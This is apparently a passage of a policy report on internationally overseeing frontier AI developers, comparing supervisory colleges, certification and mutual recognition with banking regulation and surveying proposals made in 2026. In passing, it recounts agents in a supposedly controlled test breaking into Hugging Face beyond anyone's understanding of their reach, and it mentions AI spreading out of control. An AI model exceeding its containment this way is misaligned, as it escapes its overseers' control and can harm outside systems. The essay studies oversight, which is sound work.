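Certification lets other countries put pressure on the home country. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, by checking whether their oversight met an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

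In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in May 2021 that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. Because the penalty fell on the airlines, they had a reason to press their government for better oversight.

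The threat works less well against a country that makes a product other countries want. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. If the United States failed the assessment, the EU would have to take Company A's model away from 100 million of its residents or admit that the certificate meant little. It would also be very hard to trace which imported goods had been designed with an uncertified model. Certification looks more promising for countries that Company A might move to. A Gulf state that wanted to rent it a data centre would have good reason to meet the standard if failure meant losing access to chips.

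*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four forms an international agency could take: a commission to build scientific agreement, an organisation to set standards and monitor whether countries meet them, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions*, a review published the same year by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts the proposals into seven models, including an emergency-response body. Only an organisation that monitors or enforces standards would do much of what a bank supervisor does.

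An international agency's main attraction is neutrality. A host could believe the agency's assessment of Company A more easily than an American one, even if both used the same tests. But an agency can examine only what governments let it see. The International Atomic Energy Agency can count something definite, because it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI agency could count chips and computing power, but it could not determine from those whether a model was safe.

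Mutual recognition requires the least of governments. Each country keeps its own rules and accepts test results from authorities it trusts. The United States and the EU do this for inspections of medicine factories, but even there the American regulator took from November 2017 to July 2019 to recognise inspectors from every EU member state. Mehta proposes recognition agreements for AI, along with a common format for reports.

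If authorities recognised one another's tests, Company A would not have to repeat the same cyber test in four countries, but the repetition has some value. If a team has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, one team misses it 20% of the time, while two independent teams both miss it only 4% of the time. Authorities should therefore recognise one another's routine tests and repeat those where a miss would do the most harm. Recognising a test also doesn't settle how to respond to its result, since Washington and Brussels may accept different levels of risk.

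These arrangements can be combined. Company A's college could use mutual recognition for most of its testing, include the AI Office as a joint member for Europe, and use certification for any country that wanted to host the company's data centres.

### Objections to the banking analogy

Many people will doubt that anything from banking applies to AI. Mehta borrows heavily from the Basel rules but concedes that the comparison fails in several places.

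The most basic problem is measurement. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can check one figure against the others. AI capability has no such identity. Mehta's nearest equivalent is a score called effective compute-at-risk:

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. *A* is how autonomous the model is and *R* is how many systems and people it can affect, both scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most extreme system in the industry. If *C* is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, *A* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.5, the score is 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A second assessor who chose 0.6 for *A* and 0.3 for *R* would get 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, less than half the first score.

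A more serious weakness is that a model in an isolated test scores close to zero because it has very little reach. Mehta sets a small minimum for *R* to allow for this and would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also supposed to be in a controlled test, and nobody at OpenAI understood how far they could reach until it was too late. Because *A* and *R* are relative, an unchanged model's score can also fall just because other companies have released more powerful models. Authorities may be able to use the formula to rank models, but not to determine which are safe.

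Still, bank supervisors cooperated for more than a decade before they agreed on the 8% capital rule. Disagreement continued afterwards because banks used their own statistical models to make their assets look less risky. Under the latest Basel standards, a bank cannot use those models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. A college for Company A could start by comparing evidence and explaining disagreements, and adopt a common measure later if a good one emerged.

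Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers would give AI oversight a false appearance of rigour. The figures would be estimates based on other estimates, and the American agencies meant to use them are not inclined to enforce anything. Mehta replies that the scores are a way of collecting measurements, which trial exercises could correct or discredit. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it would be a poor defence of a law that let Company A release any model scoring below a fixed number.

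Speed is another difficulty. Mehta estimates that AI improves in cycles of weeks to a few quarters, while a credit cycle lasts several years. An EU banking college can take four months to agree on one bank's capital. But banks can also collapse quickly. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, the day before it closed. Supervisors prepare for this by making banks hold reserves, and AI authorities could likewise agree in advance that a dangerous test result automatically triggers tighter controls, as Mehta suggests. This answers only part of the objection, because sudden withdrawals are familiar events, while a new model may be dangerous in a way that no existing test covers.

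When a bank collapses, a central bank can lend it money, but Mehta points out that nothing comparable exists for an AI system that has spread out of control. I would give this difference the most weight when copying the crisis arrangements, because they assume that officials can make a company safe over a weekend. The lack of a comparable remedy makes it more important to examine models early, which is an argument for a college with access to models before release.

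Bank supervisors have a reason to treat each other fairly that is weaker in AI, because few countries are home to a frontier developer. Canada is home to the Toronto bank and host to many foreign ones, so its supervisor has to treat others as it would like to be treated. The United States is home to most leading AI developers and depends much less on foreign ones. Hosts have other things to trade, such as access to their markets, skilled testers and, in the Dutch case, the machines that make advanced chips. Having few home countries also means fewer governments have to agree. Mehta thinks common minimum standards in the US, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to stop companies from seeking out lax rules.

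Governments also treat advanced models as security assets, which they rarely do with a bank's loan book. The American export controls of June 2026 are the best evidence for this objection. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former central banker, drew the opposite lesson. According to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, he argued that relying on a few powerful models creates the kind of risk that links between banks created in 2008. Both views can be right, since a government may guard a model closely because so many others depend on it. Security concerns do not rule out all inspection. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But those inspectors counted missiles without studying how to build them, whereas a college needs some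 of the details that make a model dangerous. A college that handles the most sensitive results will probably work only among close allies.

The United States and China will not sit in one another's colleges, but each college covers only one company and its main hosts, so Company A's could work without China. Competition with China is a harder problem because it affects what the American authority is willing to do. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that higher forms of global agreement are unlikely. Only an arrangement that includes both countries could remove that pressure, and it would have to rely on much less trust than a college does.

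### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments have proposed several international arrangements since the summer, but none is a college of supervisors. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that 20 countries at the UN General Assembly in September called for stronger oversight, while the United States rejected any push to regulate. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* had already described the two largest AI powers as moving further apart.

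The UN has gone furthest with the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues described. Its General Assembly established a panel of 40 independent experts in August 2025, and the panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face incident, in September 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) points to the use of incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

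Each of these options could belong to a different arrangement. A college could handle incident reports about one company, while an international agency could collect them from all companies, as aviation bodies do with accidents. The panel can advise on the choice but cannot inspect a developer. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a stronger arrangement than the panel. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he called for a multilateral framework by the following year with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). That sounds most like an international agency, though he did not say who would run it or what powers it would have.

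The EU is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, writes that the EU sees a better chance of one since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress was an opportunity but would take time. A pact of common rules would resemble the Basel standards more than a college of supervisors. Its value would depend on whether Congress also created an authority to apply the rules.

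Britain's proposal is more specific. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
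- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The compact would therefore begin as common standards. If governments then accepted the institute's tests in place of their own, the compact would become a form of mutual recognition. Its standards could also be used to certify jurisdictions, but Burnham has not proposed trade penalties.

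Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting may keep British law from clashing with the eventual standards. But Britain would then be asking others to guarantee independent checks that its own institute cannot legally require.

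The United States and China have taken a narrower step. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel resembles the incident notices in Company A's schedule but doesn't include the shared evidence or joint tests. Even so, if an American company's agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power network, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. Such a channel works only if the government sending the message knows what happened, and in July OpenAI itself took weeks to find out.

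Canada's proposal borrows most directly from finance. Evan Solomon, the country's AI minister, told G7 counterparts in September that he wanted a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release. Carney, who once chaired the Financial Stability Board, had said such a body would make sense (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). European civil society groups have asked the EU to back the plan. On 3 December, Solomon said that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

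The comparison with the Financial Stability Board is a little misleading, because that board does not examine individual banks. It sets standards, reviews how its members apply them and publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system. A board that tested models before release would be closer to an international agency. It would need access to Company A's secrets, and the American government might refuse to allow that.

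A board modelled closely on the Financial Stability Board would be easier to create. Without holding any model's weights, it could list the developers that need a college, review whether each home authority was doing its job, and bring the colleges together when the same weakness appeared in several companies' models.
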